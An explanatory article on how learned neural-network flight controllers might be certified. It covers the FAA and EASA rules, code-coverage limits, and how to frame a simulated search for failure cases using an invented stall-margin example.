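# Certifying learned flight controllers by searching for the cases in which they fail

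## What a learned flight controller is and what certification asks of it

A learned flight controller is a control law whose behaviour comes from training. A control law is the rule that turns measurements of an aircraft, such as its speed, height and attitude, into commands. In a conventional aircraft, an engineer writes the rule as a set of equations and can explain each number in them. In a learned controller, the rule is usually a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training sets the weights, often many thousands of them, and nobody can explain why any single weight has the value it does.

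Before a learned flight controller carries people or flies over them, an aviation authority needs good grounds to believe that it will not crash the aircraft in an untested state. One way to provide them is to search by computer for states in which the controller fails, either by running it in simulation or by analysing it mathematically. How much such a search can establish depends on what the controller does, how its makers trained it, and what certification already requires of flight software.

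### The closed loop

An aeroplane is cruising at 3,000 metres, and its controller holds that height by moving the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. A downdraught pushes the aeroplane down to 2,995 metres. The sensors register the lost height and the rate of sinking, the controller outputs a small elevator deflection, the nose rises and the aeroplane starts to climb. A fiftieth of a second later, the sensor readings are slightly different, and so is the deflection. The controller, aircraft, sensors and air form a closed loop, because each of the controller's outputs changes its next input.

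In symbols, let $x_t$ be the state of the aircraft at step $t$, $y_t$ the sensors' reading of it, $u_t$ the command and $w_t$ the disturbance, here the downdraught. Then

$$u_t = \pi_\theta(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the controller with weights $\theta$ and $f$ is the physics of flight.

A flight controller works in a feedback loop, so testers can tell whether an error in its output is dangerous only by running the whole loop for many steps. An elevator command that is one degree off may do no harm, because the next sensor reading reflects its effect and the next command corrects it. But if the sensors lag, the same error can reinforce the motion the command should damp, and the nose then swings further on every cycle.

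### Two ways to train a controller

The simpler way is to copy something that already works. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report, define supervised learning as inferring a function from labelled data, that is, from correct examples of its inputs and outputs. For a controller the examples are pairs of a reading $y_i$ and the right command $u_i$, and training looks for weights that make the mismatch small:

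$$\min_\theta \sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(y_i) - u_i \rVert^2 .$$

The examples may come from an expert pilot, a slower conventional algorithm or a table. A table over five quantities, with 40 values for each, already has about 100 million entries, and a far smaller network can replace it on a modest flight computer. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance logic for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table of scores for each possible manoeuvre, and researchers then trained small networks to reproduce it. Errors in copying can compound when the network flies the aircraft. A small mismatch moves the aircraft slightly off the path the expert would have flown, into states that appear less often in the examples, where the mismatch tends to be larger.

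Reinforcement learning does without an expert. The controller flies in a simulator, a reward function scores each step (points for holding height, a large penalty for a crash), and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(x_t, u_t)\Big],$$

with $\gamma$ a discount slightly below one. This can find control laws that no engineer would have written down, which is its attraction. But the quantity it raises is an average over simulated flights. A state that turns up in one flight in a million hardly moves that average, so a controller can score very well and still crash every time it meets that state. Any fault in the simulator also finds its way into the controller. Agogino and colleagues set reinforcement learning aside and confine their recommendations to supervised training.

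### Surfaces or manoeuvres, frozen or still learning

Some learned controllers move the control surfaces directly, as in the height-holding example. They act many times a second, and the states that matter are those of the aircraft itself, such as airspeed, angle of attack, mass or a stuck actuator. Others, such as ACAS Xu, issue manoeuvres like "turn left" or "climb" for an autopilot or pilot to carry out. ACAS Xu acts about once a second, and the states that matter are mostly relations between aircraft, such as distance, bearing and closing speed. Both kinds of controller run in a closed loop and can cause the loss of an aircraft, but a search for failures must vary different quantities for each.

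*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a function from Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, that recommends a cruising altitude to the crew. The function uses a compact neural network in place of a computationally heavy algorithm. Collins chose it for a certification trial because little could go wrong, since the function only makes a recommendation that the pilot can refuse.

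Controllers also differ in whether their weights stay fixed or change in flight. A controller that keeps learning in flight might cope with a damaged wing that no designer foresaw, but it is a poor fit for certification. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) excludes in-flight learning because the aircraft would be flying on a model that nobody has verified. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" systems and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, will start with the learned ones.

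Agogino and colleagues use "online" learning to mean only that training examples arrive one after another, which can happen in a laboratory. The important distinction is whether the model is static once in service. A maker may still retrain a static model on data from service and install the new version, but that version is a new controller, and evidence about the old one does not automatically apply to it. From here on, "learned flight controller" means one with frozen weights unless the text says otherwise.

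### Severity, probability and assurance level

In the United States, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations is the governing rule for large aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, sets out one accepted way of complying with it. The analysis considers each failure condition, which is a condition that arises from one or more failures or errors and affects the aeroplane, its occupants or other people, taking account of flight phase, weather and outside events. Loss of pitch control on approach is an example. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition must be. The severity of the effect also determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorously the developer must work. Durand and colleagues reproduce the correspondence between severity and assurance level from the industry's system-development standard.

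| Failure condition | Effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra workload | Order of 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
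| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The FAA explains the catastrophic target as meaning that a condition is "not anticipated to occur" in the whole working life of all aeroplanes of a type. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours. At a rate of one in a billion per hour, the expected number of occurrences in that time is 0.06.

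The FAA explains the origin of the figure in an appendix. In the 1960s, while working on Concorde, the British authority estimated the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a target of $10^{-7}$ for all systems together. It then assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them: $10^{-7}/100 = 10^{-9}$. The FAA has kept the number because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable, but it warns against relying on it alone. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and a calculation of $10^{-9}$ does not suffice if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

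Learned controllers fit awkwardly into this scheme. The FAA distinguishes a failure, after which a part no longer functions as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, and it reserves the probability figures for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. A network whose weights give the wrong elevator command at low speed and high mass is still working as built. Three redundant computers running the same weights would all give the same wrong command, so redundancy, aviation's usual remedy for unreliable parts, does not help. Under the FAA's definitions, this flaw looks like a development error. The circular addresses such errors through development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct them, with rigour in proportion to the severity of the hazard.

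Durand and colleagues nonetheless propose to compute the probability that the model fails over its whole operating domain, using a list of the conditions it will operate in and their expected proportions. The proposal is sensible, but this probability depends on which states the aircraft happens to meet rather than on parts wearing out, so the result is only as good as the assumed proportions.

A search looks for failure cases. A failure case is a particular starting state and sequence of disturbances that together make the closed loop break a stated requirement. For example, it might specify the aircraft's mass and airspeed and a gust two seconds before touchdown. Regulators use the similar term "failure condition" to mean an effect, graded by severity. Thousands of failure cases may lead to one failure condition, and a failure case that breaks a passenger comfort requirement may have no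 effect on safety.

### Tests from requirements, and coverage of the code

Exhaustive testing was once the usual method. The FAA still allows it for simple systems, but says that for integrated or complex ones it may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. For software, the substitute is DO-178, a standard from the industry body RTCA. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces its history. Edition B, published in 1992, added more software levels, which are based on the worst effect that anomalous behaviour could have on the aircraft. Edition C, which regulators recognised in 2013, is an update of B, not a rewrite.

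Under this standard, testers derive tests from requirements, never from the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that this second step is needed because a full set of requirement tests can show that the software does what its developers intended, but not that it does nothing else. Code that traces to no requirement may go unexecuted in every test and then run in flight. Measuring coverage exposes such code, and the developer must account for it.

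The coverage requirements get stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision in the code must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *DO-178C Guidance*, published by Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, lists the same requirements for the current edition.

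Suppose the software limits pitch if airspeed is low (A) or angle of attack is high (B). Two tests, one with only A true and one with both false, produce both outcomes. Code that omitted B would pass both tests. MC/DC requires a third test, with only B true, which exposes the omission. In general, MC/DC needs at least $n+1$ tests for a decision with $n$ inputs, while testing every combination takes $2^n$. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example with 36 inputs and 100 tests a second. Trying all combinations would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

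### Why coverage says little about a network

None of this applies well to a neural network. Under DO-178C, developers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the results. A neural network's code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies a function. The loop is much the same whether the network lands an aeroplane or sorts photographs, because the weights determine its behaviour. Durand and colleagues contrast a network's parameters, which derive from example data, with those of a conventional yaw controller, which derive from physics or from requirements. Nobody can trace the effect of a single network parameter on the output.

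Coverage doesn't help either. A single input runs through the entire loop, so it executes practically every statement. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can yield 100% coverage. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) observes that MC/DC fails in different ways depending on the function inside the neuron. Tanh is a smooth curve with no branches, so full coverage is trivial. The common ReLU function passes positive sums through and turns negative ones into zero, which makes each neuron in effect an if-then-else. Full coverage is then intractable, because 300 neurons allow up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, about $10^{90}$.

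Researchers have tried to make coverage meaningful for neural networks by measuring it on the neurons themselves. An early proposal, neuron coverage, measures the share of neurons that at least one test activates. This is too easy to satisfy, because in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) two test inputs reached 100% coverage on a small network that reads digits. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews the finer measures that followed. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach, and others adapt MC/DC to neurons in neighbouring layers.

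However, a coverage measure that is harder to satisfy is not necessarily more informative. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for an image classifier. The study tested whether sets with higher coverage on one of the MC/DC-like measures also contained more adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make the network misread them. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs. Five simpler measures had no moderate or strong positive correlation either. These were image classifiers, not controllers, and the share of adversarial images is only a proxy for a test set's ability to find faults. Still, a coverage percentage deserves less weight for a network than for ordinary code.

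*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* explains why code coverage doesn't carry over to neural networks. A programmer writes a condition in an if-statement with a scenario in mind, such as airspeed being too low, so covering the conditions amounts to covering scenarios. Nobody assigned a meaning to a neuron, so covering neurons doesn't ensure that any particular scenario is tested. The alternative is to cover the space of inputs, which for a flight controller means operating states and the disturbances that follow them.

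A tester can still check a learned controller against its requirements, for example by running the closed loop and confirming that the aeroplane stays within 50 metres of its set height. But certification also includes a check for behaviour that nobody intended, and that check is lost with a learned controller. A search for failure cases might replace it.

### Three claims an applicant might make

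An applicant, the company that asks for certification, could come back from such work with any of three claims about the 50-metre requirement:

- "We checked every state." This would establish that the requirement held at each member of a declared finite set, and nothing about states between the members without a further argument.
- "We searched hard and found nothing." This would establish that a particular method, with a particular budget and simulator, turned up no failure case, which is evidence that such cases are rare or hard to reach but not that there are none.
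- "We proved it." This would establish that no state in a declared set, even an infinite one, can lead to a breach, provided that the mathematical model behind the proof matches the real aircraft.

The wording of an application can blur the difference between a search, a check of every state, and a proof. "Ten million simulated flights without a loss" sounds like a check of every state, but it describes a search that found no failures unless those flights covered the entire declared set. "A formally verified network" sounds like a proof about the aeroplane, but the proof may cover only the network's outputs over some range of inputs, without modelling how the aeroplane responds to them.

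## What the rules require of learned components today

As of October 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has binding rules written for learned components in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed guidance and is turning it into rules. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, and an international committee is writing an industry standard that both authorities may adopt. An applicant with a learned flight controller has to work out from these texts whether the authorities expect a check of every state, a search for failures, a proof, or none of these.

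### EASA's guidance and draft rules

EASA published the most detailed text, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI. Many of its numbered objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", methods that EASA expects to accept. The guidance is not law, and EASA calls it neither definitive nor detailed. But the agency can apply it to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out how the applicant will settle a particular certification question. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, several manufacturers and suppliers had applied on this basis by 2025, and EASA's first approvals were due by the end of that year.

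The levels in the title describe how much the system does without a person, and are separate from assurance levels A to D. At Level 1, the system assists a person who takes every action. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved. A network that moves the elevator seems to belong at Level 2 if a pilot is ready to disconnect it, although at fifty commands a second the pilot can judge only the resulting motion. On an aircraft that flies without human oversight, the same network would be at Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover. Issue 02 also focuses on supervised learning, leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue, and excludes controllers that keep learning in service.

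On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first formal step towards rules by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. On its page for the proposal, EASA presents it as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the general AI law that came into force in 2024. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as covering Levels 1 and 2, with supervised and unsupervised learning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would classify systems by their authority and then adjust the assurance requirements according to each system's effect on safety, as it does for conventional systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet answered them.

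This first proposal does not change how aircraft are certified. A second, planned for 2026, is to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. According to the terms of reference for the work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the regulations that EASA intends to amend include the one on initial airworthiness, under which new aircraft types are approved. The terms of reference also name Issue 02 as the basis for the whole task, so its wording is a good indication of what the final rules will require.

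EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems. European guidance for controllers trained by reinforcement learning therefore exists only as a draft.

### What Issue 02 asks an applicant to show

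EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the learning process. It aims to produce a trained model that meets its requirements and works on inputs that were not in its training data. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance follows a W, adding a second V for learning. In this second V, the developer prepares data, trains a model and verifies it, then converts it into flight software and verifies it again.

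The applicant starts by defining the operating domain, which EASA calls the operational design domain. This means listing parameters such as airspeed, altitude and mass, with a range for each, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. EASA also expects the applicant to identify edge cases and corner cases, which are usually states with one parameter, or several at once, near their limits. Experts then review whether the list of parameters is correct and complete. The objectives that bear most directly on untested states are these:

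| Objective | What the applicant should do | What EASA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| DM-08 | Confirm that the operating domain and the data sets are appropriate | Check that the test data cover the whole domain |
| LM-04, LM-14 | State numerical bounds on performance with new data, then verify them | Statistical learning theory or a large test set |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability over the whole domain | Disturb the inputs in nominal, edge and corner cases |
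| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Corner cases, inputs from outside the domain, adversarial cases |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the model is complete | Cover all pairs of domain parameters |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion to flight software preserved the model's properties | Specific methods, for example formal ones |

#### Covering the domain

Issue 02 comes close to enumeration in two places. One is a method for judging whether a data set is complete. The applicant divides the range of each parameter into intervals, which splits the domain into multidimensional boxes, and counts the data points in each box. An empty box reveals a gap in the data, but the presence of data in a box doesn't show that the controller flies safely there.

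*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reads these passages as requiring evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. EASA's own wording is less strict. The agency asks for "the necessary level of completeness", gives the boxes as an example, and accepts that the assessment will usually need a good deal of expert judgement.

The other place is the objective on completing verification, which requires coverage of all pairs of parameters. Suppose a domain has ten parameters, each divided into ten intervals. There are then $10^{10}$ boxes, far too many to simulate each one in detail. But there are only 45 pairs of parameters, each with 100 combinations of intervals, or 4,500 combinations in all. Every test covers 45 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover them all. However, these tests can all miss a failure that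 occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low airspeed, high mass and a stuck actuator. EASA does not specify how finely to divide each parameter either, and a coarser division makes the requirement easier to meet.

#### Two meanings of stability

The stability objective has the strongest wording on coverage, since it applies to the whole operating domain. EASA calls a trained model stable if small fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, do not upset its output. This differs from stability in control engineering, where a closed loop is stable if the aircraft settles down again after a disturbance.

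A controller's output can vary smoothly with its inputs and still make the aeroplane unstable. Suppose an error of ten centimetres in the measured height changes the elevator command by only a hundredth of a degree. The output is smooth, but if the command has the wrong sign, the nose goes down whenever the aeroplane is too low, and each correction makes the height error larger. Ordinary tests would reveal a wrong sign at once. They could more easily miss a network that responds smoothly everywhere but, at one combination of speed and mass, responds too strongly given the lag in the sensors.

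To cover "the whole domain", an applicant needs either a measure of coverage or a mathematical argument about the states between the tests, and the objective prescribes neither.

#### Bounds on performance with new data

For generalisation, which is how well a model performs on data it has not seen, EASA asks for numbers. It gives the following bound from statistical learning theory as an example:

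$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $G$ is the gap between the average error on the training data and the expected error in operation, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of points that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way.

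With $d = 10{,}000$, a million training examples and $\delta = 0.001$, the bound is about 0.23. For a network that errs on 1% of its training examples, the formula therefore guarantees only that it will err on at most 24% of new ones. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 170 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for neural networks, and suggests using a large separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million independent test examples lower the bound to about 0.002 at the same $\delta$, however flexible the model is.

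But both methods bound an average, which rare failures barely affect. Both also assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the readings in service. In a closed loop, that distribution depends on the controller, so a test set recorded with another controller may contain few of the states that the new one reaches.

#### Robustness, and the one search that EASA describes

The robustness objective comes closest to requiring a search. EASA wants applicants to consider "adversarial" test cases, which may disturb the expected behaviour but do not derive from the requirements, so applicants must find them in some other way.

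EASA suggests that optimisation algorithms could act as an adversary by searching for an input that defeats the model, and gives mixed-integer linear programming as an example. This method represents each ReLU neuron's state, on or off, as a binary variable, and a solver then searches for the worst input within given limits. This is a full worst-case search, but EASA writes only that applicants "could" use it. The objective does not specify how many cases to find, the minimum effort or when to stop.

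The search EASA describes also tests one input to the network at a time. It might find a combination of sensor readings that produces an alarmingly large elevator command, but it would miss a sequence of gusts that takes the aeroplane 50 metres from its intended height through commands that each look reasonable.

In the same objective, EASA lists formal methods, which establish properties by mathematical proof, as a promising option, but considers the current ones limited to local evaluations, such as the region around a single input. It is firmer about the conversion to flight software, where it expects specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary. A network trained with one kind of arithmetic on a workstation may run with another on a flight computer, and the applicant must show that the change preserves its properties. Such a proof shows that the two versions of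 the controller agree within a tolerance, but not that either one flies the aeroplane safely.

#### The closed loop

EASA asks applicants to test the model on its target hardware, then within its subsystem with realistic connections to the sensors. For the fully integrated system, it refers them to existing development standards. Flying the height-holding controller in simulation and measuring how far it strays from 3,000 metres would therefore count as ordinary system testing, for which Issue 02 adds nothing specific to learned components.

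An earlier stage of EASA's work addressed failures more explicitly than Issue 02 does. The W-shaped process came out of a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of avionics based on machine learning. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that evaluating a trained model includes understanding its failure cases, which the developer can then pass to the safety assessment. They developed the process around camera-based functions, so these cases are presumably images that the network misreads, not flights that go wrong. Under Issue 02's objective on evaluating the trained model, the applicant passes on measured performance instead.

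The wording of Issue 02 does not require applicants to enumerate operating states or search for worst cases, but it permits both. In practice, an applicant would struggle to produce adversarial cases without some kind of search.

### The FAA's approach through individual projects

The FAA set out its strategy in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance and has explained its expectations to industry in a series of technical meetings. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe both. The roadmap contains principles but no detailed requirements. The FAA wants to keep existing certification methods where they are adequate and to start with low-criticality functions. It also sees experimental aircraft, unmanned aircraft and cargo operations as ways to gain experience first.

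When a project needs something new, the FAA and the applicant record in an Issue Paper how the applicant will show compliance. Collins Aerospace went through this process for its cruising-altitude adviser. It first submitted a white paper describing the network and its operating domain, the training data and how the company had collected them, and test results on accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA approved the Issue Paper. The method applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

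This is a precedent, but only for a level D function, where a poor recommendation wastes some fuel or time. Accuracy on a representative set of test data is a sensible measure of such a function because rare bad answers do little damage. For a controller that moves the elevator, rare bad answers are the main concern.

The FAA also has a list of characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then support with evidence. In Bezzecchi and colleagues' account there are six:

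- precision, or how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data;
- behaviour, both intended and unintended;
- expected error, a statistical measure of the model's error in use;
- level of confidence, a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- data completeness, meaning that the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

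None of them mentions enumerating operating states or searching for failures. Data completeness again concerns where the data lie, and precision and expected error compare outputs with known answers. The definition of behaviour is awkward for a flight controller, because it counts any output as intended if the input is inside the operating domain and as unintended if the input is outside it. Taken literally, the definition classes a nose-down command that crashes the aeroplane at an ordinary airspeed as intended behaviour. The applicant would have to deal with that command under precision or expected error, where one crash among millions of good commands hardly changes the result.

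In another respect, the FAA's position suits a search for failures better than EASA's does. The FAA has criticised the draft industry standard for emphasising the development process, and wants more attention to the finished product. Flying the frozen controller through thousands of difficult simulated flights produces evidence about the finished product. An applicant could offer this evidence to the FAA through an Issue Paper, or the FAA could use one to request it, without waiting for a rule.

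### The joint standard and the highest assurance levels

Europe and the United States usually align their requirements by accepting the same industry standards, as they did with DO-178C for software. The intended equivalent for machine learning is ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing it, with the participation of EASA and the FAA. Like EASA's guidance, it has a W-shaped process and a separate layer of work for the learned component, between the system and its software.

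In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the committee planned to publish the first edition of the standard in mid-2026. That edition would cover only levels C and D because the members had not agreed on guidance for A or B. EASA worried that the standard would come too late for its rulemaking. It also wanted the text to apply to air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to reflect experience from a wide range of projects.

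It is uncertain whether the standard came out on time. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (August 2026) still cites it as a 2025 draft in open consultation. That is weak evidence of a delay, since reference lists often lag behind events. Even if ED-324 has appeared, the planned edition leaves out the two levels that matter most for flight control.

EASA sets its own limit in Issue 02. For supervised learning, it will at first accept only applications in which the learned component contains no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept applications only up to level D. EASA explains that there is little experience of using the guidance in operation, and that for several of the hardest objectives it does not yet have a method of compliance it would accept at the highest levels. For example, an applicant can satisfy the objective on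 generalisation bounds for an advisory function with a good test set, but nobody has a comparable method that would support a claim about catastrophic failures.

EASA promised to revisit the limit as experience grows. Its 2026 announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions new techniques and more autonomous systems but no change in the permitted assurance levels. Issue 03 was still a proposal in September, when EASA (2026) described its work to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, so the exclusion in Issue 02 is the last position EASA has adopted. The draft's wider scope is consistent with that exclusion because a Level 3 system can have a low assurance level. For example, an unmanned aircraft that inspects a fenced-off field may fly with no human oversight and still be unable to hurt anyone.

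### What this means for a network that moves control surfaces

On a large passenger aeroplane, a wrong elevator command close to the ground can kill everyone on board. This failure condition is catastrophic, so the controller must meet level A, and EASA's exclusion applies. The FAA intends to start with low-criticality functions and expand as its confidence grows, so such a controller would probably be among the last it considers.

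An applicant might try to lower the assurance level the network needs by limiting its authority. Suppose a conventional autopilot holds the height, the network can adjust the autopilot's elevator command by at most one degree, and a conventional limiter enforces that range. If the applicant can show that the worst possible adjustment causes at most a major failure condition, the network might qualify for level C. The autopilot and the limiter would then need the higher assurance levels.

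This arrangement is also subject to EASA's ban on reducing the assurance level of items within the AI/ML constituent, which is EASA's term for the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Under that wording, the limiter would at least have to be outside the constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the ban more broadly, to mean that a network gets no reduction merely for being part of a larger system. The applicant would be wise to settle the point with EASA before starting a design that depends on it.

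Issue 02 best fits networks trained to copy an existing algorithm. EASA normally prefers real-world test data, but for these networks it accepts a test set generated entirely by a high-fidelity model. The developer can therefore generate as many test cases as computing power allows. For a network that reproduces a table of commands, these could include every entry in the table. Much of Issue 02 also assumes that there are training, validation and test sets, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no labelled examples to divide into them.

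An applicant that gets as far as level C with a supervised network could satisfy every objective in the table above without searching for the sequence of gusts that breaks the 50-metre requirement. It could do so by covering all pairs of parameters, adding noise to the inputs at the corners of the domain, running a solver to find adversarial readings, and flying the closed loop through the tests that follow from its requirements. An assessor could still ask about the gusts, because one of the questions EASA suggested to the Asia-Pacific authorities is whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. But neither Issue 02 nor the FAA's six characteristics specifies how thorough the search must be for the answer to be yes.

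## Defining the states, the disturbances and what counts as failure

Before anyone can judge whether a search for failures was thorough, the applicant has to write down what it covers. This includes the quantities that vary and their ranges, the disturbances and faults that may occur in flight, the requirement that the controller must meet, and the simulator that computes the outcome. The ARCH-COMP competition for search tools poses its problems in this form. Each team gets an executable model and a requirement, and looks for a starting configuration and a series of inputs over time that break the requirement (Khandait et al., 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026*). Mistakes in the set-up affect every later result, because a search cannot vary a quantity that nobody listed.

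### A running example with eight variables

The following example and its numbers are invented. A learned controller moves the elevator of a small commuter aeroplane. It must keep the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, below 15 degrees for 30 seconds. Lift grows with angle of attack up to a point, beyond which the air stops following the upper surface of the wing and the lift drops. This is a stall, and the 15-degree limit is there to prevent it. Eight variables define each simulated flight.

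| Variable | Range | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 70 to 130 m/s | At low speed the elevator has less force and a gust changes the angle of attack more |
| Altitude | 500 to 3,000 m | Thinner air damps the pitching motion less |
| Initial angle of attack | 0 to 8° | A high value starts the flight closer to the limit |
| Initial pitch rate | −4 to 4° per second | The nose may already be rising |
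| Mass | 4,000 to 5,500 kg | A heavier aeroplane needs a higher angle of attack to hold its height |
| Centre of gravity | 20 to 32% of the way back along the wing's chord | The further back it is, the less the nose returns by itself |
| Gust strength | 0 to 8 m/s upwards | An upward gust raises the angle of attack |
| Gust onset | 0 to 25 s | The gust may arrive while the aeroplane is still settling |

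Six of the eight variables describe the aeroplane at the start, and the other two describe a single gust that begins suddenly and lasts two seconds. The simulator contains nothing random, so these eight numbers determine the whole flight. The operating domain is therefore an eight-dimensional box, and a failure case is a point in that box from which the angle of attack reaches 15 degrees within 30 seconds.

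The ranges in the table affect whether a failure can be attributed to the controller. An upward gust of 8 m/s that meets the aeroplane at 70 m/s immediately raises the angle of attack by $\arctan(8/70)$, or about 6.5 degrees. Even if the aeroplane starts at 8 degrees, it reaches only 14.5, and the controller still has a chance to respond. A gust of 12 m/s would add 9.7 degrees and push the same aeroplane over the limit before any controller could act. The applicant might still want to know about such a failure, but retraining the network would not fix it because the strength of the gust caused it.

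### Disturbances and faults that unfold over time

A single gust of fixed shape is a crude model of wind. At the other extreme, the wind could take a new value at every step. At 50 steps a second, a 30-second flight would then have 1,500 wind values instead of two variables, and most combinations of them would look nothing like real wind.

In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained controllers for a small uncrewed aeroplane in a simulator that combines several disturbances. A steady wind of 3 to 5 m/s blows from a random direction. Gusts come from the Dryden model, which filters random noise so that it varies over time roughly as turbulence does. The sensors are noisy, and the controller's inputs can arrive up to one step (0.04 seconds) late. The aerodynamic coefficients, which convert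 speeds and angles into forces, deviate from their nominal values within set bounds.

When the gusts are random, the applicant has to store their sequence along with the starting state, or nobody can reproduce the failure.

Variables can also describe faults. Marquis and Farhood describe a jammed control surface with a flag, which is 1 if the surface has jammed and 0 if it works, and the position in which it has stuck, from −1 (full deflection one way) to 1 (full deflection the other way). They use six numbers to cover the two ailerons and the rudder. If the commuter aeroplane had two separate elevator halves, a jam in one of them would add three variables to the eight: the flag, the position and the time of the jam.

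In their study, the controller also receives these fault numbers as inputs, on the assumption that sensors measure each surface's position. A search under the same assumption would miss any failure caused by the aircraft detecting the jam late or misidentifying it.

### From a requirement to a margin

"The angle of attack stays below 15 degrees for 30 seconds" is clear enough for a person, but a search program needs an exact form. Researchers commonly use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. In this notation, the requirement is

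$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(\alpha < 15^\circ),$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle of attack and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment in the interval", here from 0 to 30 seconds. For any simulated flight, the formula is either true or false.

The notation also yields a number, the margin, which measures how far the flight stayed from breaking the requirement. For this formula, it is the smallest gap between the limit and the angle of attack:

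$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 30} \big(15^\circ - \alpha(t)\big).$$

A flight in which the angle of attack peaks at 12.4 degrees has a margin of 2.6, while one that peaks at 15.8 degrees has a margin of −0.8 and counts as a failure because its margin is negative. The margin also distinguishes between flights that pass. A flight that peaks at 14.7 degrees has a margin of only 0.3, so looking for failures near its starting state is more promising than looking near the starting state of the flight that peaked at 12.4 degrees.

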